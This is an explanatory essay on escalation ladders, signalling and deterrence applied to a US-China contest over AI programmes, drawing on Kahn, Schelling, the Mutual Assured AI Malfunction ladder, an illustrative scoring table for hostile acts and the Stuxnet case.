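# Escalation and signalling between states in conflicts over AI

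## What escalation and signalling are, and what AI changes

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a limit at least one side thinks important. Signalling is anything a state says or does to change what a rival believes about the state's own strength and intentions. Strategists worked out much of the theory of both during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons in mind. The theory now also applies to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), because each has reasons to fear the other's success and ways to spy on, sabotage or attack the other's programme.

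In a hypothetical case, an American company is three weeks into training its largest model when the model stops improving. Engineers trace the problem to corrupted numbers coming from one group of chips. The cause could be a bad batch of hardware, a careless software update, or an intruder working for China. If US officials ignore a real attack, Chinese leaders learn that such attacks bring little punishment. If US officials retaliate for a hardware fault, Chinese leaders see an unprovoked attack and must decide how to respond. Before officials can attempt attribution, which means working out and being able to show who carried out an act, they have to establish that there was an act.

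### Kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study for the American research institute RAND, sorts escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a limit more or less knowingly because its leaders expect to gain by it or want to send a message. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. German leaders hoped it would break the stalemate, but it brought the United States into the war far sooner than they had expected.

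Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the state that takes it does not expect the other side to see it as crossing a limit. In late 1950, US-led United Nations forces drove into North Korea. US officials did not think China was likely to intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had not got through. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Even afterwards, the limit was hard to locate. Historians long put it at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records points to the 38th parallel, much further south.

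Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Any of these could explain the stalled training run. Chinese leaders might have ordered the corruption knowing that Washington would treat it as an attack. They might have ordered minor interference, believing that Americans would treat it like ordinary spying. Or their spies might have been copying the model with buggy software. The engineers would find the same corrupted numbers in each case, but the remedies have little in common. A threat can discourage deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because leaders who do not know that a limit exists cannot weigh the consequences of crossing it. Someone has to tell them about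 it. Training, clear orders and control over the people at the keyboard help prevent accidents. Morgan and colleagues warn that the remedies can also interfere with each other, as when measures meant to deter an enemy make accidents more likely.

Telling a rival where the limits lie is hard because the limits exist only in people's minds. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners fired cruise missiles at an air-defence site because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders took the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Sometimes a government does not know its own limits. Morgan and colleagues observed in 2008 that American analysts could not say with certainty how their own government would respond to the destruction of its satellites. Governments have had even less time to think about how they would respond if their AI training runs were corrupted.

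A misread incident can escalate a crisis, but war still usually requires a decision by policymakers. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024) finds few wars in history that broke out without their authorisation.

Escalation is vertical when a conflict becomes more intense, as when a state that had been copying files starts destroying machines. It is horizontal when the conflict spreads to a new area, such as a data centre in a third country. An attack through computer networks can be both at once. Morgan and colleagues think this distinction explains less than whether anyone meant to escalate.

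### Deterrence, signals and striking first

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by threatening to punish the act or to make it fail. Deterrence by punishment works only if the rival believes the threat. Rivals are less likely to believe the threat if they have more at stake than the state making it, or if they expect to stay anonymous. Deterrence by denial relies on defences such as guards, concealment, spare capacity and software that is hard to break into. The state pays for most of these in advance, and an attacker can still look for gaps in them.

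Karl Mueller points out in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that poor odds deter an attacker only if attacking has a downside, and some ways of attacking an AI programme have very little. A state might well try a hundred intrusions to get one that succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, would take advantage of this.

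Threats and defences deter only a rival who knows about them, so states use signals to communicate them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, which both set a limit and threatened a response if he crossed it. But a state can easily say the same words whatever its intentions, so much of the theory deals with costly signals. These are acts or statements that are informative because a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying them.

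Deterrence may fail because leaders think that waiting is worse than fighting. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that leaders think is imminent. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. In a contest over AI, the temptation is mainly to strike preventively. Leaders can feel it without expecting an imminent attack if they believe that a rival's laboratory will, in a few years, produce AI they cannot resist. The rival can promise restraint, but it cannot bind itself not to exploit its greater power later. This is known as the commitment problem.

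### The security dilemma

Escalation can begin even when a rival is not aggressive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. States can seldom protect themselves in ways that threaten only an attacker, as a householder does by putting bars on the windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. British ministers saw the growing German fleet as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis agrees that it was, but adds that the British often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

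The dilemma is more severe when a state would suffer more from being caught unprepared. A state that can survive a surprise can wait to see what its rival does, while one that cannot will arm early and may strike early. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet success, while advocates thought coming second would make catastrophe almost certain. People who disagree today about racing for AI often disagree about how dangerous it would be to come second.

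The dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when the tools of defence look different from the tools of attack. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an advance both in making software secure and in cyber capability. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in, and a rival cannot tell from outside which use its owner intends.

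### What a frontier AI programme consists of

A frontier programme is one that builds the most capable AI models. Its developers run huge amounts of data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, and then have the network practise hard problems by trial and error. The final values of these numbers are the model weights. Training takes specialised chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. The chips sit in data centres, which need so much electricity that power stations and transmission lines are part of the programme too. The researchers and engineers are also part of it. Mueller counts all of these as possible targets and adds chip factories, plants that build AI into products, and investors, whom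 a rival might coerce. Possible means of attack range from long-range missiles to assassination to sabotage too subtle to notice.

The effect of an attack depends on which part it targets. Bombing a data centre destroys expensive chips but leaves the model intact if the company keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere. Stealing the weights takes nothing away from the owner and gives the thief the model, although the thief still needs chips to run it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, cites RAND experts who judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. Theft usually looks like an effort to catch up, while destruction looks like an effort to hold the other side back. But a thief and a saboteur may enter by the same route, so defenders who discover an intrusion partway through can infer little about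 its purpose.

### Why the two sides find AI hard to read

Private firms do most of the leading work on AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that their timetables and incentives can diverge from those of governments, so a company's misstep might set off a crisis that no government planned. When a chief executive promises investors world-changing AI, rival intelligence services hear the promise too. Mueller observes that if the US government wanted to calm expectations, its statements would get little attention by comparison. Chinese leaders might even doubt that Washington could control what an American laboratory had built, which would make Washington's promises less credible to them.

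Progress in AI is also partly invisible. Analysts can count missiles, but advances in AI sit in datasets, private code and closed computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of AI capability are imprecise and often off target. Two governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and might enter a war each believing that it had a good chance of winning. Hidden intrusions add to the uncertainty, since a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. Outside observers can also disagree widely, as they do in the 2025 collection. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, 15 to 30 years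 away.

The civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. Software that optimises supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, say this overlap puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to show that a system is peaceful would also expose the inspected state's commercial and military secrets. A government that refuses inspection may be hiding a weapon or only protecting its industry.

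The hardest thing to judge is how much power a lead in AI would confer. According to Mueller, enthusiasts for AGI expect it to bring military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A state with all of these would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a state could gain such an advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. An AI-guided first strike would have to succeed without a realistic rehearsal, and the opponent could use decoys, randomise its movements and keep systems off the network. Turning a clever idea into a working weapon also takes engineering and production.

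Fearon makes a good case that AI will not let anyone safely invade a nuclear power, but leaders may not believe this. Rendall and colleagues point out that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Kreps concludes from this uncertainty that the period before AGI is the dangerous one, and that getting through it quickly and openly would be safer than lingering. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through published tests or the amount of computing in use, to adjust their expectations. A race gives both sides reasons to hide their progress, and without openness, moving fast would only leave less time to correct a mistake.

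### The US-China rivalry in late 2026

The United States leads in frontier models and advanced computing, while China puts more weight on spreading cheaper models through its economy and abroad, according to JPMorganChase. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think China was yet set on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The two governments are negotiating while also putting pressure on each other. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott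 Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Conflict over AI and conflict using AI

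The chip restrictions and the Shenzhen understanding address different problems, which people often confuse. States in a conflict over AI are fighting about who leads in the technology, while states in a conflict using AI have it among their weapons and may be fighting about anything. If human pilots bombed a laboratory to stop a training run, that would be a conflict over AI, even though the attack used none. A border war between fleets of autonomous drones would use AI without being about who leads in it.

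An attacker's aim cannot be inferred from the target alone. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either power might strike the other's AI sector to weaken its economy or armed forces, or to force a concession. A government that mistook such a strike for a bid to win the AI race might offer assurances about its laboratories that did not address what the attacker wanted.

Remedies for one problem do not carry over well to the others either. A rule that a human must approve every major military operation would not stop a human from ordering the sabotage of a rival's training run. A believable promise not to exploit an AI lead would not slow a crisis in which machines on both sides react within seconds. But the problems do worsen each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for the lead would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and make a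 confrontation over Taiwan, where so many of the chips come from, more likely to end in war.

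## Drawing an escalation ladder

An adviser judging a hostile act needs to know how it compares with others, such as whether it is worse than ordinary spying, and whether it is close to a limit the other side cares about. Strategists answer such questions with an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile acts from the mildest to the gravest. The most important points on a ladder are its thresholds, or firebreaks, which are limits that both sides can recognise between groups of rungs.

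### Kahn's 44 rungs

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew the best-known escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). Five years earlier, he had written as though escalation would probably run out of control. According to the British magazine Prospect, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on.

Kahn sorted his 44 rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. The examples below come from his descriptions, as reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

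| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold before the next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | A solemn declaration of resolve | Rocking the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | A show of force | Nuclear war becomes thinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | A large conventional war | Use of nuclear weapons |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | A local nuclear strike meant as a warning | Attack on the enemy's homeland |
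| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A strike on an empty desert inside the enemy's territory | All-out war between the homelands |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Weeks of hunting down the enemy's submarines and missiles | Attack on cities |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | "Spasm" war, with no restraint | None |

Kahn thought the upper rungs mattered even in mild crises, because leaders near the bottom consider what might come later when they act. He used the ladder to generate scenarios and did not mean it as a rigid template for every crisis, as Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out. He also compared it to a department store with seven floors, where leaders choose among the options on the floor they have reached.

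Herman Kahn ranked acts by more than how much they destroy. He put a worldwide blockade (rung 20) above a limited attack on the enemy's weapons (rung 19) because a blockade continues over time. He also noticed that acts can move down the ladder as people get used to them. In the mid-1950s, he wrote, Americans would have objected strongly to keeping nuclear forces ready for quick use, but ten years later hardly any did, because the practice had developed gradually. Spying on AI laboratories could become normal in the same way, if each intrusion went only slightly deeper than the last.

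Kahn's ladder is most detailed about nuclear conflict, which was his main worry. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, Morgan and colleagues count nuclear weapons in more than half of the rungs and purely conventional force in only a few. Most of what a state might secretly do to damage a rival's AI programme would fit on rung 8, which covers harassment and violence through clandestine or unattributed channels. Someone advising on AI needs to divide that rung more finely.

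### Visible limits and shared risk

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why a war would stop at one rung instead of the next. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treated limited war as a kind of bargaining between enemies who may be unable to talk. He had asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's only special merit as a meeting place is that each person expects the other to think of it.

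Limits in war can work in the same way. A river or a rule of "no nuclear weapons" can hold because each side sees it and expects the other to see it too. A rule of "only small nuclear weapons" invites argument about what counts as small. Whether an act crosses a limit may depend little on how much it destroys. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did far more damage than any later air raid, including Hiroshima, yet both American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

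For AI, "no damage to the other side's data centres" is a limit that two governments might both notice without discussing it. "No more than two weeks' delay to a training run" is a poor limit, because the attacker cannot control the delay that precisely and the victim may not know how long the run would have taken anyway.

Schelling's other idea was that leaders can threaten something they would never deliberately do. In an illustration on History News Network, two people stand on a cliff, and one will win a large prize when the other gives in. Neither can believably threaten to push the other off, since both would die. But one can dance closer and closer to the edge. To win, the dancer only has to seem more willing than the other to risk an accidental fall.

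Suppose, for example, that a state would lose 1,000 units in a war and 10 by backing down. It would never choose war outright. But if the rival is otherwise sure to yield, standing firm is better than backing down as long as the chance of war stays below 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. A state that would lose 30 by backing down could accept a risk of up to 3 per cent. The side with more to lose by backing down therefore has an advantage, provided that the other side knows it has more to lose.

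The danger can also grow even if no one acts recklessly. If each hostile act has a 2 per cent chance of setting off an unwanted war, and the chances are independent, the chance of war is about 18 per cent over ten acts and about 33 per cent over twenty. A ladder does not show this cumulative risk, because a state can commit all twenty acts on the same rung.

Critics objected that these theorists never specified how events would get out of control. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* describes crisis models in which an impersonal force called "Nature" makes some of the choices, so war can start without any leader choosing it. The objection is strong because few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. An adviser who warns that an act "risks escalation" should therefore be able to explain how the escalation could happen. For instance, sabotage software might spread from a laboratory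 to a hospital, and the deaths might push leaders into retaliating when they had not planned to.

### What went wrong with Cold War ladders

American strategists drew their ladders for a contest with the Soviet Union, but they never established how Soviet leaders would order the rungs. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at RAND, saw strong evidence that Soviet leaders understood how badly they would fare if a war went nuclear. He therefore argued in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that growing American superiority at the higher levels of violence should influence Soviet behaviour at the lower ones. Others were less sure what Soviet leaders thought. *Dangerous Thresholds*, by Morgan and colleagues, describes long, unresolved debates among analysts over questions such as whether Soviet leaders would regard nuclear attacks at sea, or on targets in East Germany, as worse than conventional air strikes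 on the western Soviet Union.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a war in an exercise called Able Archer. In the script, NATO's commanders obtained permission for a limited first use of nuclear weapons, then moved on to wider use when this failed to stop the enemy (National Security Archive, 2016). To NATO this was practice in climbing the ladder, but the Soviet side had its own list of signs by which its intelligence services expected to recognise preparations for a nuclear missile attack, and some features of the exercise matched them, according to another posting by the National Security Archive. The two sides had attached different meanings to the same movements, though historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were truly frightened.

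Earlier that year the Pentagon had tested its ladder in a secret wargame called Proud Prophet. Schelling suggested the game and directed the umpires. Several hundred people took part over twelve days of round-the-clock play, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly made the main American decisions through a stand-in. Frank Jones reconstructs the course of play in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

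The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. A conventional invasion followed, then chemical attacks on NATO air bases. When the front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, although American planners had assumed that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire after such a limited strike. Both sides went on to larger nuclear weapons and explained their moves over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear attack that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage, and the game's death toll came to half a billion.

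NATO's team went through every stage of its own doctrine in order, from direct defence to deliberate escalation to general nuclear attack, and each stage made sense to the team's members. Worryingly, this suggests that an agreed sequence of steps may not by itself restrain leaders.

But one game cannot show what would have happened in a real war. Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so the game is better evidence of disagreement among Americans than of Soviet thinking. The official report is heavily redacted, and Jones relies largely on people who took part. In an interview held by the American broadcaster WGBH, a participant in other games, from the early Cold War, recalled that the games rarely came close to any use of nuclear weapons, even though the organisers tried to push them that way.

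Kahn expected roughly the opposite of what happened in Proud Prophet. Costlow (2023) quotes his view that after a first nuclear strike both sides would probably be frightened enough to agree to a compromise and a ceasefire. Costlow also distinguishes whether a nuclear war could stay limited from whether it would be likely to. Proud Prophet bears on the second question and gives reason to doubt Kahn's confidence, but a single run of the game is not enough to estimate a probability.

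In *Dangerous Thresholds*, Morgan and colleagues object to the image of a ladder because nobody can fall up one, whereas states often escalate by accident and usually find it easier to escalate than to de-escalate. They prefer to picture people crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. They also doubt that all hostile acts can be ranked in a single order. Audiences would differ, for example, on whether trying to kill a country's leader is worse than gravely insulting its religion. Even allies disagree. During the Bosnian war, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth bombers because it thought their presence highly escalatory, while US commanders saw little political difference between them and the F-16s that could drop the same bombs.

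States can also escalate without climbing any identifiable rung. Morgan and colleagues cite the American campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War, which began as a minor nuisance and ended by destroying Japan's economy, though no single attack changed the terms of the war. Johnson (2021) observes in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that rivals may be on different rungs at the same time. He expects AI to create new rungs and new shortcuts between them, but he still uses the ladder to think about a state's options and how a crisis might grow.

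In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Rebecca Hersman argues that Kahn's ladder relied on two doubtful expectations, that states would respond in proportion and that they all understood deterrence in the same way. She would replace the ladder with the image of a "wormhole", a sudden opening through which she suggests a low-level conflict may become a strategic crisis with little in between. Disinformation and cyberattacks could cause this by reaching deep into a rival's institutions and setting off a crisis far larger than the attacker wanted. It could also happen when a system serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and an attack meant for one looks like an attack on the other. Crises among smaller nuclear powers, which have their own ideas about what nuclear weapons are for, could escalate this way too.

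Hersman also suspects that states competing hard below the level of open war may now make a strategic crisis more likely, even as conventional war becomes less likely. This reverses the Cold War theory that stability at the nuclear level made smaller conflicts safer to fight. Much of her case about disinformation consists of "what if" questions. Her examples range from a faked image of a child killed by American soldiers, which circulated in Lithuania during a NATO exercise, to the 2014 seizure of Crimea, where Russia used disinformation alongside special forces. The seizure was a serious escalation, but neither case turned into a nuclear crisis. She therefore shows where to look for a jump between rungs, but not how often one occurs. Her idea still fits AI programmes quite well, since a covert intrusion into a laboratory might threaten what a rival's leaders regard as their country's future.

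### A ladder for attacks on AI programmes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out an escalation ladder for this contest, with five steps and four thresholds, as part of its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

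| Step | Acts | Threshold before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Espionage | Spying on a developer's workplace messages, staff devices and buildings | Covert sabotage |
| 2. Covert sabotage and theft | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often | Overt sabotage |
| 3. Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants through networks; deleting code | Kinetic, meaning physical force |
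| 4. Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Broader hostilities |
| 5. Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening assets unrelated to AI | None |

A state might begin by breaking into an office messaging system to learn what a laboratory is building. It could then blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or have hackers gradually degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that proved too slow, it could openly disable the data center's cooling system. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want each government to know the escalation ladder and how ready the other is to use it, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger.

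By Schelling's standard, the two lower thresholds are weak. Covert sabotage succeeds when the victim takes it for a fault, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. A government cannot respect or enforce a limit if it cannot tell when the other side has crossed it. An attacker can also cross from covert to overt sabotage without doing anything new. If a state secretly corrupts a training run, and six months later the company finds the cause and publishes it, the state has moved up from step 2 to step 3. Physical force makes a clearer boundary, because both governments would know that something had exploded, even if they disagreed about who was responsible.

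The ranking of weight theft is also debatable. This ladder puts it level with sabotage, but a government used to stealing secrets might treat it as ordinary espionage and be surprised by the victim's reaction.

The bottom seven rungs of Kahn's ladder involve no violence and consist of gestures, declarations, mobilisation and legal harassment. The AI ladder starts with espionage and leaves out export controls, sanctions and public accusations, though Chinese leaders may well count American chip restrictions as hostile acts. It also leaves out the killing of researchers. A government could add these acts, along with steps down the ladder, such as suspending an operation or returning to talks.

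Hendrycks and colleagues offer their ladder as an example, and no government is known to have adopted it. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that states' red lines on AI are unclear, as is how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. They also ask whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported a war.

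### Rating the acts

A government can draw its own ladder by rating acts one at a time. It should begin with specific acts, because a word like "cyberattack" covers both reading an engineer's email and burning out a building full of chips. Officials then score each act from 1 to 5 on five points:

- **Damage:** how much the rival's programme loses, in equipment, time or advantage.
- **Visibility:** how likely the rival, its public and other states are to notice.
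- **Reversibility:** how hard the effect is to undo, with 5 for an effect that nobody can undo.
- **Attribution:** how sure the rival will be about who did it.
- **Civilian harm:** how much people outside the programme suffer.

Next, a separate group scores the same acts as the rival's leaders would. Its members should know the rival's writings and past behaviour. They should not see the first set of scores until they have finished, or their own scores will drift towards it. They also should not correct the leaders' views, even those that seem mistaken, since the leaders will act on what they believe. The Delphi method would work here: experts give their judgements separately, see what the others said, and revise. Morgan and colleagues used a version of it to study escalation in a confrontation over Taiwan.

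In the example below, officials in Washington consider five acts against a Chinese laboratory. The scores are invented. In each cell the first number is Washington's rating and the second is its estimate of Beijing's. Bold type marks a difference of two or more.

| Act | Damage | Visibility | Reversibility | Attribution | Civilian harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff messages | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 9 |
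| Copy the model weights | **1 / 4** | 1 / 2 | 5 / 5 | **2 / 4** | 1 / 1 | 10 / 16 |
| Secretly corrupt a training run | **2 / 4** | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | **2 / 4** | 1 / 1 | 8 / 14 |
| Disable a data centre's cooling | 3 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | **3 / 5** | **2 / 4** | 15 / 20 |
| Hit the data centre with missiles | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 23 / 24 |

In this example the two capitals nearly agree about the missiles and roughly agree about reading messages, but they disagree about the steps in between. Washington gives copying the weights a 1 for damage because the laboratory still has its model, while Beijing gives it a 4 because a lead that took years to build is gone. Beijing's total for the theft, 16, is slightly higher than Washington's total for openly disabling the cooling system, 15. American officials could approve the theft as routine spying and meet the response they would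 have expected to an open attack.

The attribution scores differ for another reason. Washington is thinking about what Chinese investigators could prove, but Chinese leaders may blame the United States on much less than proof, because they can think of few other states with both the skill and the motive. Hiding the evidence would not remove that suspicion, so Washington should plan for a response even to an operation that leaves no trace.

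Officials can settle some of these differences by gathering more intelligence. If the two sides disagree about civilian harm because Beijing knows that the data centre also handles hospital records, better intelligence would bring their scores together and might lead officials to rule out the act. It won't resolve the disagreement over stolen weights, which is about how much a lead in AI is worth. Until officials know more, they should place the act on the rung where the rival would put it, and have political leaders decide on it rather than an intelligence agency. They can also tell the rival how they would regard the same act against their own laboratories.

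The totals are useful for spotting surprises but should not set the order of the rungs by themselves, because adding the scores treats all five points as equally important. In Washington's column, copying the weights scores 10 and corrupting the training run scores 8. Without reversibility, the scores are 5 and 6, which reverses the order. A sum also cannot show a threshold. An act that kills two night guards may score lower than a long power cut and still cross a limit that the power cut does not. A better approach is to look for places where the kind of act changes, such as the first physical destruction or the first death, and ask whether both governments would notice the change.

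Officials should also rate a campaign as a whole, since twenty small intrusions may look to the victim like one large attack. They should note beside each act how the rival could respond. A state that can bomb a data centre but cannot get into its network may have no response between a protest and a missile strike. Morgan and colleagues call this an escalation dilemma, a choice between leaving an act unanswered and crossing a further threshold to answer it. An attacker may see the rival's lack of a matching response as an advantage, but that lack also makes the rival more likely to jump up the ladder.

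The scores need redoing as a crisis develops. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that thresholds nobody had seriously considered beforehand repeatedly emerged during the Cuban missile crisis. The group playing the rival should therefore keep working once a crisis begins, and someone should have the authority to stop a planned operation when its scores change.

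## Placing espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks on the ladder

The first three steps of the AI ladder (espionage, covert sabotage and overt cyberattack) can all begin with the same break-in. An adviser may therefore struggle to tell which step an intruder has reached, and will fear that the next one is coming. Most of the evidence suggests that hacking doesn't usually lead to something worse, but nearly all of the evidence comes from disputes in which neither side thought its survival depended on the machines under attack.

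### Why spying and preparing to attack look alike

Most serious cyberattacks require work inside the target's own network, where the attackers have to learn how it is set up and write code to suit it, whereas a country can design, build and test a missile at home. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a government that wants the option of attacking later must therefore break in long beforehand. If the victim finds the intruders, he adds, it cannot tell whether they are about to attack, are preparing for a war that may never come, or only want to read the files.

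Governments also break into foreign networks to protect their own. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims and next targets were. The NSA could call this defence, but Chinese officials who found the intrusion would have had little reason to agree. In Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma, a version of the security dilemma that Jervis described, each side intrudes on the other's networks in order to secure its own.

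Military planners call the groundwork for a cyberattack "operational preparation of the environment", and it overlaps heavily with spying. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites planners at US Cyber Command who estimated that reconnaissance, defence and attack share the first 90 per cent of their work, which is finding a target and getting a fix on it.

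The victim can sometimes infer what intruders want from where they are. Hackers in the controls of a power station are probably preparing an attack, because there is little to read there. But *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might escalate a crisis between the United States and China, finds no foolproof way to tell spying from preparation for an attack, partly because intruders can change their purpose without any visible sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 had originally come to spy. For the same reason, intruders cannot reassure their victim by promising only to read files. Even if the promise were sincere, they could change their purpose later, and making it would reveal where they are.

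Suppose security staff at a Chinese laboratory discover that an intruder has had access to its training cluster for five months. The intruder may have been measuring the laboratory's progress, copying its model or waiting for an order to sabotage it. Even if the logs show what the intruder has done so far, the staff cannot learn from them what the intruder's government will order next.

Even a trivial intrusion can cause alarm at the wrong moment. In 1998, when tension with Iraq was high, someone got into the US military's logistics and communications networks. A general on the Joint Staff worried that the intruders could disrupt a deployment, and parts of the government began preparing a response. Investigators then traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

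*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes four ways leaders might react to finding an intruder in their networks during a crisis. They might use force because the intrusion itself frightened them, or because they already had other reasons to fight. They might dismiss the threat as bluster. Or they might take it seriously but hold back because the dispute was not worth a war. Only the first reaction would make hacking an independent cause of escalation, but a crisis makes that reaction more likely. There may be no time to remove the intruder and clean the network, leaders already suspect the worst of their rival, and the specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present. Defenders also search harder in a crisis, so they tend to discover old intrusions when they look most threatening.

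### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for sabotaging an AI programme is Stuxnet, malicious code that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. It was meant to slow Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon without an air raid.

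The attack on Natanz took months if not years of reconnaissance. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, the security firm Kaspersky found that spying code came first and that the information it collected shaped the code that did the damage. The damaging code was so closely tailored to Natanz that it would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, somewhat more than a tenth of those at the plant. The length of the resulting delay is disputed. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal a year later, found the evidence inconclusive and thought the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance. They disagreed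 even though international inspectors regularly counted the machines at the plant. AI laboratories have no such inspections, so a state that sabotaged one would know even less about what it had achieved.

Iran did not respond with military force. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges, and engineers replaced them. In 2012 Iranian hackers attacked American banks, to little effect, and wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco after months inside its network. A leaked NSA document from 2013 described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's response therefore came about two years later and was limited to cyberattacks, though it spread to private companies and a third country.

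Stuxnet was covert sabotage (step 2) while it stayed hidden, and exposure moved it towards step 3. It is also hard to separate from physical force, because the code broke machinery much as a small bomb might have. Iranian leaders may have held back because no bomb had fallen, or because they had no good military option against the United States and Israel, and the case doesn't show which. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, but that was fifteen years later and after a nuclear agreement, so it would be a stretch to say that Stuxnet led to the bombing.

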